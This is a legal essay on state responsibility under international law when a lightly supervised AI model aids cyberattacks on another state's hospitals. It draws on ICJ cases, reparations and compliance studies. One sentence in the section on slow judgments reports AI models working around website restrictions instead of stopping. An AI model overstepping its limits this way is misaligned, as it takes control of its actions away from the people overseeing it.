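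B would still need to show that some inquiry available before the release would have revealed the risk. This may be hard, because people often discover what a model can do only after its release, when they connect it to other software or let it work on a problem for longer. If the best tests available at the time missed the model's ability to break into networks, A could argue that no reasonable regulator would have found it. But if the company's own tests had found it, A could have learned of the risk by asking the company for the results.

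Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, would go further and make monitoring part of due diligence. On this view, a state cannot prevent cyberattacks from its territory unless it monitors the networks and infrastructure there, so monitoring is the most important step in meeting the duty to prevent. A state that failed to monitor would be at fault for that failure and could not plead ignorance.

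Many governments would resist this. The UN's experts declined in 2021 to ask states to monitor everything on their networks, and Okwori acknowledges that monitoring raises problems of privacy and of capacity in poorer states. A government that treats due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary is unlikely to accept a demanding version of it.

The case for monitoring is stronger for AI developers than for networks, because there are few frontier developers and a regulator can test a model before its release without reading anybody's messages. Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) proposes also using the companies that rent out computing power as a point of control, since they can identify their customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. Luo argues that a state could meet its own duty by regulating these companies in proportion to the risk, not that international law binds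 them directly. If A had required them to keep records, it might also have evidence of who ran the model. But the criminals could avoid these controls by running a published model on their own machines.

### Reasonable supervision without an agreed standard

Even if A knew of the danger, B has to show what a reasonable government would have done about it. In its most recent guidance, the advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on climate change, the ICJ wrote that states had to take measures "reasonably capable" of meeting their emissions targets, such as legislation and an enforcement mechanism. A could have both for AI and still regulate it lightly.

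B would therefore look for benchmarks elsewhere. A's own law would be the most useful, because A could hardly call a test unreasonable after requiring it by statute. B could also cite other governments' rules, such as the European Union's requirement that providers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A would reply that one jurisdiction's rules are not an accepted international standard. Industry practice might be more persuasive. If most developers checked customers' identities before giving them access to a model's hacking abilities, and A let one company skip the check, B could argue that the company could plainly have afforded it.

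American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would avoid. Suppose a pre-release test costs $2 million and lowers the chance of an attack by one percentage point, and the attack would cause $1 billion in damage. The test avoids an expected loss of $10 million, so requiring it looks reasonable. International courts have not adopted this formula, and it would do little to resolve a dispute between A and B, because they would disagree about how much the test lowers the chance of an attack.

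B's case would also be stronger if it accused A of a specific omission. Ignoring a written warning about this model would be the easiest fault to prove, followed by failing to enforce an existing rule. It would be harder to prove that A should have passed a new law, and hardest to prove that a law A did pass should have been stricter. Legislatures routinely decide how strict a law should be, and judges from fifteen countries may be reluctant to overrule them.

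*Bosnia v. Serbia* suggests that a state that made some effort is much less likely to be held responsible than one that did nothing. The ICJ said a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that were within its power and might have helped. Serbia's claim that it had been powerless did not fit its known influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, and Serbia did not show that it had taken any initiative. In practice, the defendant may need to produce evidence of its own efforts, even though the claimant formally has to prove the breach.

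### The test for causation

Before it awards compensation, the ICJ requires a causal link between the breach and the loss that is "sufficiently direct and certain". It has added that the link it requires may vary with the rule the state broke and with the kind and scale of the harm.

Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, divides causation into two parts in a 2026 post. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the conduct. Legal causation means that the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding somebody responsible. In a due-diligence case the conduct is an omission, so to establish factual causation the judges must decide what the criminals would have done if A had supervised the company properly.

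### Why Bosnia received no compensation

The ICJ made this comparison in 2007. It considered whether the Srebrenica massacre would have happened even if Serbia had used every means it had to prevent it, and could not conclude "with a sufficient degree of certainty" that Serbia would have succeeded. It therefore ruled out compensation for the failure to prevent genocide, by thirteen votes to two. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database* notes that Bosnia had not explicitly asked for money, which may have made the refusal easier.

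The Court thus applied a much stricter test to compensation than to breach. Serbia was in breach because it failed to take steps that *might* have helped, but it would have owed compensation only if those steps *would* have worked. This seriously hurts claimants in due-diligence cases, because careful supervision usually makes harm less likely without ruling it out.

Suppose a decent testing rule would have cut the chance of a successful attack on the hospitals from 80 per cent to 30. If the attack succeeded, the chance that the rule would have prevented it is (80 − 30) / 80, or 62.5 per cent, assuming the rule could not have provoked an attack that would otherwise not have happened. That would be enough in an ordinary civil lawsuit, where the claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, but probably not under the approach in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. The Court also awarded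 Bosnia no compensation for the lost chance of preventing the massacre.

### Why Uganda had to disprove causation

The DRC claimed reparation from Uganda for what rebel groups and other third parties had done in Ituri, the district that Uganda's army had occupied. Uganda relied on the 2007 ruling to argue that the DRC had to show that this damage would not have occurred if Uganda had done its duty. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument and held that Uganda owed reparation for a particular injury in Ituri unless it proved that its failure had not caused that injury.

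The judges did not follow *Bosnia v. Serbia* because that judgment dealt only with the duty to prevent genocide and had not tried to set a general rule for other duties of prevention, and because Uganda's case concerned an occupation. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* stresses that the Court derived the burden of proof from the nature of Uganda's duty of vigilance as an occupying power.

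B could use this ruling to argue that *Bosnia v. Serbia* does not govern AI claims, which seems right, since the Court confined that judgment to genocide. B could also use it to argue that A should have to disprove causation, because A controlled the company and had better access to the evidence. This second argument is much weaker, because an occupying army controls the place where the harm happens, while A controlled neither the hospitals nor the criminals.

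The DRC's claims for damage outside Ituri show how B would fare without that help. There, the DRC had to prove that Uganda's support for a rebel group was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of each type of damage. It also claimed 45 per cent of some other losses to which several states and groups had contributed, arguing that Uganda had influence over about that much of the country. The Court found that this figure had "no basis in law or in fact".

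The Court was less strict about proof of the amount of damage. Uganda wanted proof of who lost what, where and when, but the Court held that in cases of mass injury it could estimate the total without naming every victim, and in exceptional cases award a global sum within the range the evidence supports. It also appointed four experts, over Uganda's objection, to estimate deaths, property damage and lost natural resources. If hundreds of hospitals lost their systems, B would not have to document every cancelled operation. But the Court takes this approach only when the evidence leaves no doubt that the wrongful act caused some injury.

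### Private companies and many contributors in the climate opinion

Greenhouse gases come from nearly every country, and private companies emit a large share of them. Some governments argued before the ICJ that these two facts prevented a state from being held responsible. The Court disagreed on both points, but its opinion is not binding.

The Court explained that the state's wrongful act is its own failure to regulate companies with due diligence, so the question of attributing their conduct to the state does not arise. A state may be responsible, for example, if it did not take the legislative steps needed to limit private emissions. As Van Asselt notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, what companies do therefore affects both what a state must do and whether it has done enough. This reasoning is B's clearest support for its basic theory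 of the case, provided that it also applies to software.

On causation, some governments argued that nobody could ever prove a link between one state's conduct and a particular climate loss, while others wanted the Court to presume a link. The Court accepted neither view. A claimant has to show that climate change caused the event, which science can often establish, and then how far the damage is due to a particular state. The Court conceded that the link is "more tenuous" than with local pollution, but thought its usual test was flexible enough. It added that an injured state can pursue one wrongdoer without pursuing all the others.

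However, climate claimants have better data than B would. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and governments have reported their emissions under a UN treaty for decades, so scientists can work out each state's share of the total. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how much each AI model contributes to crime, and researchers could not simply add such contributions together.

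### Dividing responsibility among several actors

The Court wrote in 2022 that when several actors cause a loss, sometimes one must repair all of it and sometimes each is responsible for a part. It repeated the second point in its climate opinion. Lawyers are still debating how to calculate each actor's share. Halder's *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that the judges accepted the principle, rather than avoiding the problem, and left others to turn it into a workable method. Halder cites Federica Paddeu and Miles Jackson, who observe that international practice on allocating responsibility remains under-developed.

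Past emissions are an obvious starting point for dividing responsibility for climate change, but the hospital case has no similar measure. The criminals chose to attack, the company released the model, A failed to supervise the company, state C failed to stop the criminals, and the hospitals may have neglected to update their software. If the loss were divided according to blame, most of it would fall on the criminals, who probably can't pay. More would fall on the company and A if it were divided according to who had the power to prevent the attack.

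B would do better to argue that A owes the whole amount. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to compensate Britain for all its losses, regardless of who laid the mines. In its commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission concluded that tribunals do not normally reduce reparation merely because someone else contributed to the harm. It made exceptions for a victim's own negligence and for losses that clearly come from another cause alone. So the criminals' part in the attack would not by itself reduce what A owed, but the hospitals' old software might, if using it was negligent.

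### Who holds the evidence about the model

B can examine the hospitals' computers, which may show how the attackers got in but will rarely show which model helped them. B would need to get most of the other evidence from the company or from A.

| Evidence | Usual holder | What it could prove | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of users' requests and the model's answers | The company or its cloud provider | That the attackers used this model, and for which steps | Any logs are on the attackers' machines |
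| Model weights | The company | How much the model could help, if experts rerun the attack | Anyone can run the tests, including B |
| Safety tests from before the release | The company, sometimes a regulator or outside tester | What the company knew, and what A could have learned | No change |
| Letters and internal memos | A's government | What officials knew and did | No change |

The ICJ can ask a government for documents, but it cannot search an office or punish a refusal, and it has no authority over the AI company. It has also been reluctant to hold missing documents against a defendant. In the *Bosnia* case, Serbia refused to disclose papers of its defence council. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh wrote in dissent that the Court should have sought them, and that Serbia's refusal should at least have led the judges to draw inferences more freely. He thought Bosnia was at a huge disadvantage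 because the judges neither drew such inferences nor shifted the burden of proof. Judge Mahiou, who also dissented, was worried that the Court could not have established the facts without the work of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. No international body does comparable investigative work on AI incidents.

If A is the United States, B could also ask American courts for help, since they can order companies to produce evidence for a foreign or international proceeding. The Gambia did this for its case against Myanmar. In 2021 a magistrate judge in Washington ordered Facebook to hand over material from accounts it had removed, but a district judge overturned the part covering the contents of users' posts and messages, because of a law on the privacy of stored communications. That law might also protect the attackers' conversations with the model, though it would not obviously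 protect the company's safety tests.

### A criminal in a third state, and a model that others could replace

A would probably argue that the criminals, not its regulators, caused the losses. This argument is unlikely to succeed by itself, because the duty exists to guard against harm by other people. Marques, who writes about states' own use of AI, argues that a known method of attack is foreseeable and so does not break the chain of causation, and that only very sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might. By the same reasoning, an ordinary break-in using the model would not break the chain between A's failure and the hospitals' losses, but a wholly new way around the model's safeguards might.

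The criminals' presence in state C also makes little legal difference, since C's failure to stop them would not excuse A. But it could matter a lot in practice, because C's police are best able to seize the attackers' computers, and if C doesn't cooperate, B may never learn which model they used.

A's best defence is that another model would have served the criminals just as well. If so, the attack would have happened even if A had supervised this company perfectly, and B would get no compensation under the approach in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. The Court's willingness to deal with several causes at once doesn't defeat this defence, because the other models did not contribute to the attack but would have if this one had been unavailable.

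B could respond by having experts attempt the same break-ins on copies of the hospitals' networks, first with the company's model, then with the best alternative available at the time of the attacks, and then with no AI. Suppose the criminals attacked 200 hospitals and got into 12, and the tests suggest they would have got into 5 with the alternative. If proper supervision would have kept the company's model out of their hands, A's failure would account for about seven of the 12 break-ins. B's claim would be much smaller if the company's model had only a small or temporary lead over its rivals.

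The defence would also depend on where the alternative models were made. If they were all made in A, better rules there would have covered them too, and A could not use its failure to regulate one company as an excuse for failing to regulate another. But if a foreign model with public weights was just as good, the defence is strong. The United States and China could each correctly point to the other's models.

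### What American disclosure rules could prove

American state laws may soon produce some of the evidence that B needs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit serious risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law that takes effect on the same date as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

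The federal government has used voluntary commitments instead. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

These documents could help B prove what the United States knew. A published framework that lists cyberattacks as a serious risk would make it hard for officials to claim that nobody had foreseen such attacks. An incident report would be better evidence, because it concerns a particular model and has a date. International law treats California's agencies as part of the American state, so B could argue that a report to them gave the United States notice even if nobody told the federal government.

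Audits could also help B show what the government might have done. An audit that recommended stronger access controls would identify a practical measure that officials could have insisted on. The accord suggests that Washington had some influence over the companies, since it persuaded six of them, without passing a law, to accept outside auditors by the end of the year.

B might not see the most useful documents, though. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. One of the main triggers for a report is a catastrophic risk, which the state defines roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that closed a few hospitals for a week might therefore never produce a report. Auditors hired under the accord may report only to the companies that pay them.

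The United States could use the same rules in its own defence. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, and three state laws, a federal accord and a file of audits would be good evidence that American authorities had taken the risk seriously. Serbia had no comparable evidence. B would have to answer that requiring a company to describe a danger does not make it reduce that danger, and that a government which knew this much should have done more.

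Much would then depend on when officials learned of the danger and how quickly they acted. Suppose a company reports on 1 March that criminals have found a way around its model's safeguards, and the attack on B's hospitals comes on 20 April. If officials made the company fix the problem or suspend access within days, B's claim would probably fail. If they left the report unread for seven weeks, it would be B's best evidence.

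## How long cases take and what they yield

If state B convinces a court that state A supervised its company too loosely, state B still has to wait for the court to decide on compensation and then for state A to pay. Albania paid Britain 50 years after explosions damaged British destroyers. Uganda made its first payment to the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) 24 years after the war began. Bosnia received no money, and the Rohingya have received none so far.

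### Five cases from harm to payment

| Case | Harm | Claim | Ruling on responsibility | Decision on money | First payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trail Smelter* | From 1925 at the latest | 1927, when the US government took up the complaint | March 1941 | April 1935, by treaty; April 1938, by the tribunal | Due by November 1935 |
| *Corfu Channel* | October 1946 | May 1947 | April 1949 | December 1949 | 1996 |
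| *Bosnia v. Serbia* | July 1995 | March 1993 | February 2007 | February 2007: no compensation | None |
| *DRC v. Uganda* | 1998 to 2003 | June 1999 | December 2005 | February 2022 | September 2022 |
| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* | 2017 | November 2019 | November 2026 | Still to come | None yet |

These dates give the following intervals.

| Case | Claim to ruling | Ruling to first payment | Start of harm to first payment |
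|---|---|---|---|
| *Trail Smelter* | 14 years | Payment came first | About 10 years |
| *Corfu Channel* | 1 year 11 months | 47 years | 50 years |
| *Bosnia v. Serbia* | 13 years 11 months | No payment | No payment |
| *DRC v. Uganda* | 6 years 6 months | 16 years 8 months | 24 years |
| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* | 7 years | Pending | More than 9 years so far |

In the table, Bosnia's claim predates the harm because Bosnia sued over earlier crimes in the same war. The Srebrenica massacre took place more than two years after the case began.

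The four ICJ cases took an average of 7.3 years to reach a ruling on responsibility, but they were harder than most. Lawyers often quote an average of about four years for all the Court's cases. Any such average depends on whether it includes cases that states withdrew or that ended as quickly as Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates. In recent years the Court has had around twenty or more cases pending, and the same fifteen judges sit in nearly all of them. Smaller panels can hear cases only if the parties agree.

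### Where the time goes

According to the IIMM's chronology of The Gambia's case, the first 32 months covered interim orders, the opening written argument and Myanmar's objections to jurisdiction. The two sides then spent 29 months exchanging written arguments on the merits, and waited almost 13 more for hearings, which lasted less than three weeks. The judges deliberated for nearly ten months, although the Court has told the General Assembly in its annual reports that it needs no more than six on average.

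Extensions explain very little of this. Myanmar asked for two during the merits stage and got three months, then a week. It gained much more time by objecting to jurisdiction, because under the rules of the International Court of Justice an objection suspends argument on the merits. Myanmar objected in January 2021, and the Court rejected the objections on 22 July 2022. A defendant can therefore gain a year and a half even if its objections fail.

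A defendant can challenge jurisdiction more than once, as Serbia did when it was part of Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia objected to jurisdiction in 1995 and lost in 1996. In 2001 it asked the Court to revise that ruling, and the Court refused in 2003. Yugoslavia also filed counterclaims in 1997 and withdrew them in 2001.

In the DRC's case, most of the delay came after it had won. The Court left the two governments to negotiate a sum, and they talked for more than nine years before the DRC returned to court in 2015. The judges then took almost seven years to decide the amount. The Court has also left compensation to a later phase in the Myanmar case, so it seems unlikely to set an amount before 2029.

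If B filed its hospital claim in April 2028 and the case moved at the pace of the Myanmar case, B would get a ruling on responsibility in 2035 and a decision on money some years later. Governments can move much faster if both want to finish. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in July 1985, and within a year the two countries had asked the UN Secretary-General for a binding ruling and received one. France had to apologise and pay $7 million. But France had a reason to hurry, because the agents worked for the French state and two of them were in a New Zealand prison. A home state that denied wrongdoing would have no such reason.

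### What claimants asked for and what they received

Britain's claim in *Corfu Channel* was easy to value. Britain asked for £700,087 to replace one destroyer, £93,812 to repair the other and £50,048 for the dead and injured sailors, and the Court awarded the full amount. Albania refused to pay, and Britain blocked the return of Albanian gold that the Allies had recovered after the war. The two governments settled in 1992, and Albania paid $2 million in 1996, when Britain released the gold. The award had been worth about $2.4 million in 1949, and American prices had risen more than sixfold by 1996, so Britain received roughly an eighth of the award's real value.

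The DRC got a much smaller share of its claim. It sought over $11 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *UN court orders Uganda to pay $325m to DRC for incursions* (2022), and received $325 million, less than 3 per cent of that. The Court awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources, according to its press release, *The Court fixes the amounts of compensation due* (2022).

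In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the Court estimated that Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. It awarded $225 million for those deaths and for injuries, rape, the use of child soldiers, and the displacement of 100,000 to 500,000 people in Ituri alone. Even if the whole sum had been for deaths, it would have come to between $15,000 and $22,500 each.

The ICJ rejected some of the DRC's claims outright, and some of B's could fail for similar reasons. The court refused any compensation for damage to the Congolese economy as a whole because the DRC had shown neither a sufficiently direct link to Uganda's conduct nor a basis for even a rough estimate. It also dismissed the claims for military property and for the state electricity company, reasoning that the government should have been able to produce better evidence about its own assets. B could probably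 document the cost of rebuilding the hospitals' networks, but it would have much more trouble recovering compensation for working days lost across the country, or for people who put off treatment because they no longer trusted the hospitals.

### Whether losing states pay

When a court or tribunal has fixed a sum, the losing state has usually paid eventually. Britain paid the *Alabama* award within a year. In 2018 Nicaragua paid Costa Rica $378,890 for damage to a wetland about five weeks after the ICJ fixed the amount. But the sample is tiny. By the time of the Uganda award, the ICJ had set compensation in only four cases since it opened in 1946.

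The Court let Uganda pay in five annual instalments of $65 million, with 6 per cent interest on late payments. *Uganda makes first damages payment over Congo War* (The Guardian, Nigeria) reports that the first instalment arrived on the due date, 1 September 2022. Uganda's government had called the award "unfair and wrong". *Kampala pays war reparations to Kinshasa* (Africa Confidential) attributes the payment to President Museveni's wish for better relations with the Congolese president, which suggests that the judgment alone might not have been enough to make Uganda pay.

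Uganda's last instalment was due on 1 September 2026, as Ventura notes in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. Eight days later the Congolese justice ministry announced a first phase of collective reparations worth $120 million, according to Radio Okapi's *RDC : une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée* (2026). Four provinces are to receive $30 million each for public projects. One instalment would not cover the $120 million, so Uganda has probably paid more than once.

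Victims had benefited little from the money before then. Justice Info's *The scandal of victims' funds in DRC* (2026) reports allegations of massive embezzlement from the fund that receives Uganda's payments. Sengenya's *Chaos and corruption* (2026) describes disputes over how many victims there were and how much each should get in Kisangani, a city where Ugandan and Rwandan troops fought each other. The ICJ can do little about this, because Uganda owes the money to the DRC, and the Congolese government distributes it. Patients' families in B would depend on their own government in the same way.

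### The forms of reparation

A responsible state must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of its wrongful act. The ICJ's predecessor laid down that rule in 1928, in a dispute over a factory Poland had taken from its German owners. The state should first restore the earlier situation, unless that is impossible or the burden would far outweigh the benefit. It must then compensate for any remaining damage that can be measured in money, including lost profits. For harm that restoration and compensation don't repair, it owes satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology, in a form that doesn't humiliate the state. It must also stop any continuing breach, and a court can require assurances that the breach won't be repeated.

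In the hospital case, A could make the company delete stolen records or withdraw the model from its servers, but it couldn't recall published weights or bring the dead patients back to life. A could pay compensation for new networks, extra treatment and the deaths. It could also admit that it had supervised the company badly, which some families might value more than money.

A court has some discretion over which of these remedies to order, and it may choose the mildest. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ treated its finding of breach as sufficient satisfaction for the failure to prevent genocide, and declined to order guarantees against repetition. Verfassungsblog's *Remedies as the Real Test in The Gambia v Myanmar* (2026) criticises this as a habit of announcing major findings but ordering little reparation. The Myanmar judgment went much further. Hofbauer and Janig point out on EJIL: Talk!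 that it was the first in which the Court ordered reparation for the benefit of the victims at the request of a state that had not itself been injured.

No international court would add punitive damages, which some national courts, especially American ones, award beyond the loss to punish bad conduct. The International Law Commission wrote that compensation between states is not meant to punish or make an example of anyone, and the ICJ stressed in the Uganda case that reparation is compensatory. One reason is that states are legally equal, so none has the authority to punish another. Another is that taxpayers would bear the fine, and most of them had no say in the breach. The Commission discussed for more than two decades whether the worst breaches should count as crimes by the state, but dropped the idea before finishing its articles in 2001.

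This affects A's incentives, because A would owe no more for ignoring ten written warnings than for ignoring one if the damage was the same. A court also could not raise the award to make up for the careless governments that nobody sues.

### Losses that no state could pay

The duty to make full reparation has no upper limit. An earlier draft of the Commission's articles said that reparation must not deprive a population of its means of subsistence, but the final version omitted this limit. In the Uganda case, the ICJ did not decide whether a defendant's poverty should reduce what it owes, because it was satisfied that Uganda could afford $325 million.

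After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, governments, companies and individuals claimed about $350 billion in compensation. A UN commission awarded $52.4 billion, or about 15 per cent, and Iraq finished paying in January 2022. It paid only because a coalition had defeated its army and the Security Council took a share of its oil revenue, and nobody could force the United States or China to pay in this way.

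Suppose instead that an AI-enabled attack cost other countries $10 trillion, which is within the range of estimates for COVID-19. That is nearly two years of the US federal government's entire revenue. No administration would pay it, and a court that ordered payment would probably damage its own standing more than American finances. If A expected to pay at most $100 billion, its liability would be the same for a $1 trillion loss as for a $10 trillion loss. A judgment might then be useful mainly for the finding of breach, or as a starting point for negotiating a much smaller fund.

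### Enforcement when the defendant has a veto

The UN Charter requires every member to comply with ICJ decisions in cases to which it is a party. If one side does not comply, the other can appeal to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures to enforce the judgment. The Council has never ordered such measures. The United States, China, France, Britain and Russia can each veto a resolution, and most of the leading AI developers are based in the first four.

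In 1986, the ICJ found that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for full compliance. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then voted by a large majority to call for compliance, but its resolution had no legal force. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a government friendlier to the United States took office.

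B could not rely on American courts either. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that those courts could not enforce an ICJ judgment about Mexican prisoners on death row unless Congress gave it effect in domestic law. Texas executed one of the prisoners later that year.

A defendant state without a Security Council veto may still be protected by an ally that has one. Myanmar's government called the genocide ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). France responded that ICJ rulings are binding and said it would seek a Security Council meeting (The Jerusalem Post, *France seeks UN Security Council meeting over Myanmar rejection of ICJ ruling*). The meeting is set for 7 December 2026, and the broadcaster DVB Burmese (2026) asks whether China and Russia will use their vetoes to protect Myanmar again.

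Other governments can apply pressure without the Security Council. Two months before the judgment, the Special Advisory Council's *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) set out a plan that included General Assembly resolutions, trade measures and sanctions. These measures might hurt Myanmar, which is poor and isolated, but few governments would try them against the country that supplies their cloud computing.

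### Two years for Myanmar to report

Myanmar has until November 2028 to report what it has done to let the Rohingya return and how it proposes to compensate them. Some 1.2 million Rohingya are in Bangladesh. Even a government that accepted the judgment would find it very difficult to make their return possible. The Arakan Army, a rebel group, now holds nearly all of Rakhine State, including the areas to which most refugees would return, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar's Rohingya win landmark genocide ruling, but return home remains distant* (2026). *Foreseeing Outcomes* (Liljeblad, 2026) concludes that justice for the Rohingya depends on groups that the judgment does not bind.

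The delay made this worse. The army lost the territory in fighting that broke out in late 2023, about four years after The Gambia filed its case. If the Court had ruled before then, its order would have gone to a government that still controlled most of the land. That government might well have refused to comply anyway, but today it can also say that it is unable to. In *Repairing a Genocide*, Moffett (2026) thinks turning the order into real redress may be the harder test.

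A home state could lose control of an AI model long before the case ended if the company published the weights or a thief copied them.

### Slow judgments and fast technology

The Gambia filed its case six days after OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs, on 5 November 2019. In October 2026, a month before the judgment, Anthropic reported that its models had worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping. While the judges deliberated, breaches reported to Japan's privacy regulator rose from fewer than 200 a month in the spring to 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com, and many probably involved AI.

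A ruling in 2035 on how A supervised a model in 2027 would therefore concern a technology that nobody used any more. The judges would have to assess A's conduct by what it could have known at the time, so they would spend years reconstructing the tests and safeguards of 2027. The ministers responsible would probably have left office, and the company might no longer exist. A government deciding this year whether to require a test would be considering compensation that a later government might have to pay.

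A judgment can still guide other states, however late it comes for the claimant. Lawyers and governments cited *Corfu Channel* for decades before Albania paid anything, and they still rely on it in debates about cyberattacks. In *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect expected the judgment in that case to influence other cases under the Genocide Convention. According to Verfassungsblog, weak enforcement makes the wording of an order more important, because other governments, national courts and prosecutors can hold a state to specific obligations more easily than to a general call to comply.

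Rulings on AI would stay useful longest if they addressed how governments should supervise companies, rather than which safeguards were adequate for a particular model. A ruling that a state must test a dangerous product before its release and act promptly on written warnings would be as useful in 2035 as in 2027. No state has yet filed a case that could produce either kind of ruling, so the first is unlikely before the 2030s.

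States that mainly want guidance could get it sooner from an advisory opinion. The General Assembly asked for the one on climate change in March 2023, and the Court delivered it in July 2025. The opinion on the Chagos Islands took 20 months.

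## Studies of whether courts and treaties change what states do

A ruling on how governments should supervise AI companies could change what governments do in three ways. The losing state could obey, for example by paying for the hospitals' new networks. Other home states could tighten their own laws in response to the ruling. And a government could supervise its developers more carefully from the start because it feared being sued. Only the last is deterrence in the strict sense, and only it could help before anyone is harmed.

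Researchers know most about obedience, which is the easiest of the three to observe, and least about deterrence.

### Whether losing states obey the ICJ

The two best-known counts of ICJ judgments give quite different impressions. Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, used Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams's dataset of 92 disputes that led to a judgment between 1947 and 2003. They sorted the disputes by how the defendant had consented to the court's jurisdiction.

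| Basis of consent | Obeyed | Did not obey | Not rated | Share of rated cases obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | 12 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| Treaty clause | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| Optional clause declaration | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 25 | 14 | 53 | 64% |

On these figures, a home state that B brought to court under an old treaty would be less likely to obey the ruling than one that had agreed to go to court. But more than half of the disputes have no rating, and the 40 per cent comes from only ten cases, so reclassifying two would raise it to 60. Posner and Yoo also acknowledge that states may submit only simple or low-stakes cases by special agreement, which would produce the same pattern.

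Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, found full compliance in nine of 14 cases and partial compliance in the other five. Special agreements made no visible difference, since three of the five states that had signed one complied only in part.

Some of the gap comes from how the studies count compliance. Paulson gives credit for partial performance and covers a period that begins after the United States defied the Nicaragua judgment. Posner and Yoo treat *Corfu Channel* as a failure, although Albania eventually settled. Paulson also cites a warning from the ICJ's registrar that a government's declarations may not match its conduct and that a judgment's effects may appear only long afterwards. Llamzon (2008), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, also disputes the view that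 states disobey mainly when their consent was weak. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply?*, lists pressure from the international community among the factors that affect compliance.

Even a perfect compliance rate would not show that the ICJ makes governments careful, because a state could obey every judgment against it and still supervise its companies badly until somebody sued.

### The dispute over independent courts

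Posner and Yoo used these figures as part of their argument that independent courts are no more effective than dependent ones and may be less so. They call a court independent if its judges serve fixed terms and states accept its jurisdiction before a dispute arises. In a dependent court, the two states in the dispute choose the judges for that case. Posner and Yoo argue that judges chosen this way try to satisfy both sides, while independent judges may follow moral ideals or the interests of other states, in which case governments ignore their rulings.

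Their main evidence for dependent tribunals is a list of 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989. States obeyed in 206 of the 220 cases with a recorded outcome, or 94 per cent. If states disobeyed in all the others, the rate would be 44 per cent. They also cite the tribunal that Iran and the United States set up after the hostage crisis, which has resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims. But that tribunal could pay American claimants from Iranian money that the two governments had set aside in advance, and no home state is likely to make such a deposit for AI accidents.

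Helfer and Slaughter (2005) reply in *Why States Create International Tribunals* that compliance is a poor measure of effectiveness. A tribunal can have perfect compliance without changing anything if the rules it enforces are undemanding, and it may change a great deal by enforcing demanding rules even if states often fall short of them. This seems right. A court that told governments to test dangerous AI models might get patchy compliance and still achieve more than one that told them to continue what they were already doing.

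Helfer and Slaughter also object that Posner and Yoo left out many of the courts that private parties can use. Posner and Yoo themselves scored the European Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) highest on both independence and effectiveness. They attribute the European results to an unusually close political community. Helfer and Slaughter answer that this cannot explain the result for the WTO, which then had 147 members.

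These three successes give B little reason to expect similar results from the ICJ. National judges and officials apply the European courts' rulings in their daily work, and the WTO can authorise the winning state to retaliate through trade, but the ICJ has neither advantage.

### European rulings that changed laws in other countries

In *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change*, Helfer and Voeten (2014) asked whether a European Court of Human Rights ruling against one country changes policy in others. They studied the rights of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people in the Council of Europe's then 47 member states. Because European attitudes were becoming more liberal anyway, Helfer and Voeten also tracked policies on these rights that the court had not ruled on. If both kinds of policy had changed equally fast, that would have suggested the rulings made no difference.

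A ruling against one country made reform substantially more likely across Europe. The effect was largest where the public was hostile to sexual minorities but national courts could use the European precedent to strike down laws, or where the government had no ideological objection to reform. Voeten, quoted in The Dish's *When Rulings On Human Rights Work* (2013), says that urban, secular governments with tolerant publics tend to reform without any ruling, while rural, religious and nationalist ones tend to resist regardless. In The Monkey Cage's *The Imperfect but Real Effects of International Institutions on LGBT Rights* (2013), Voeten calls the court's influence successful but limited.

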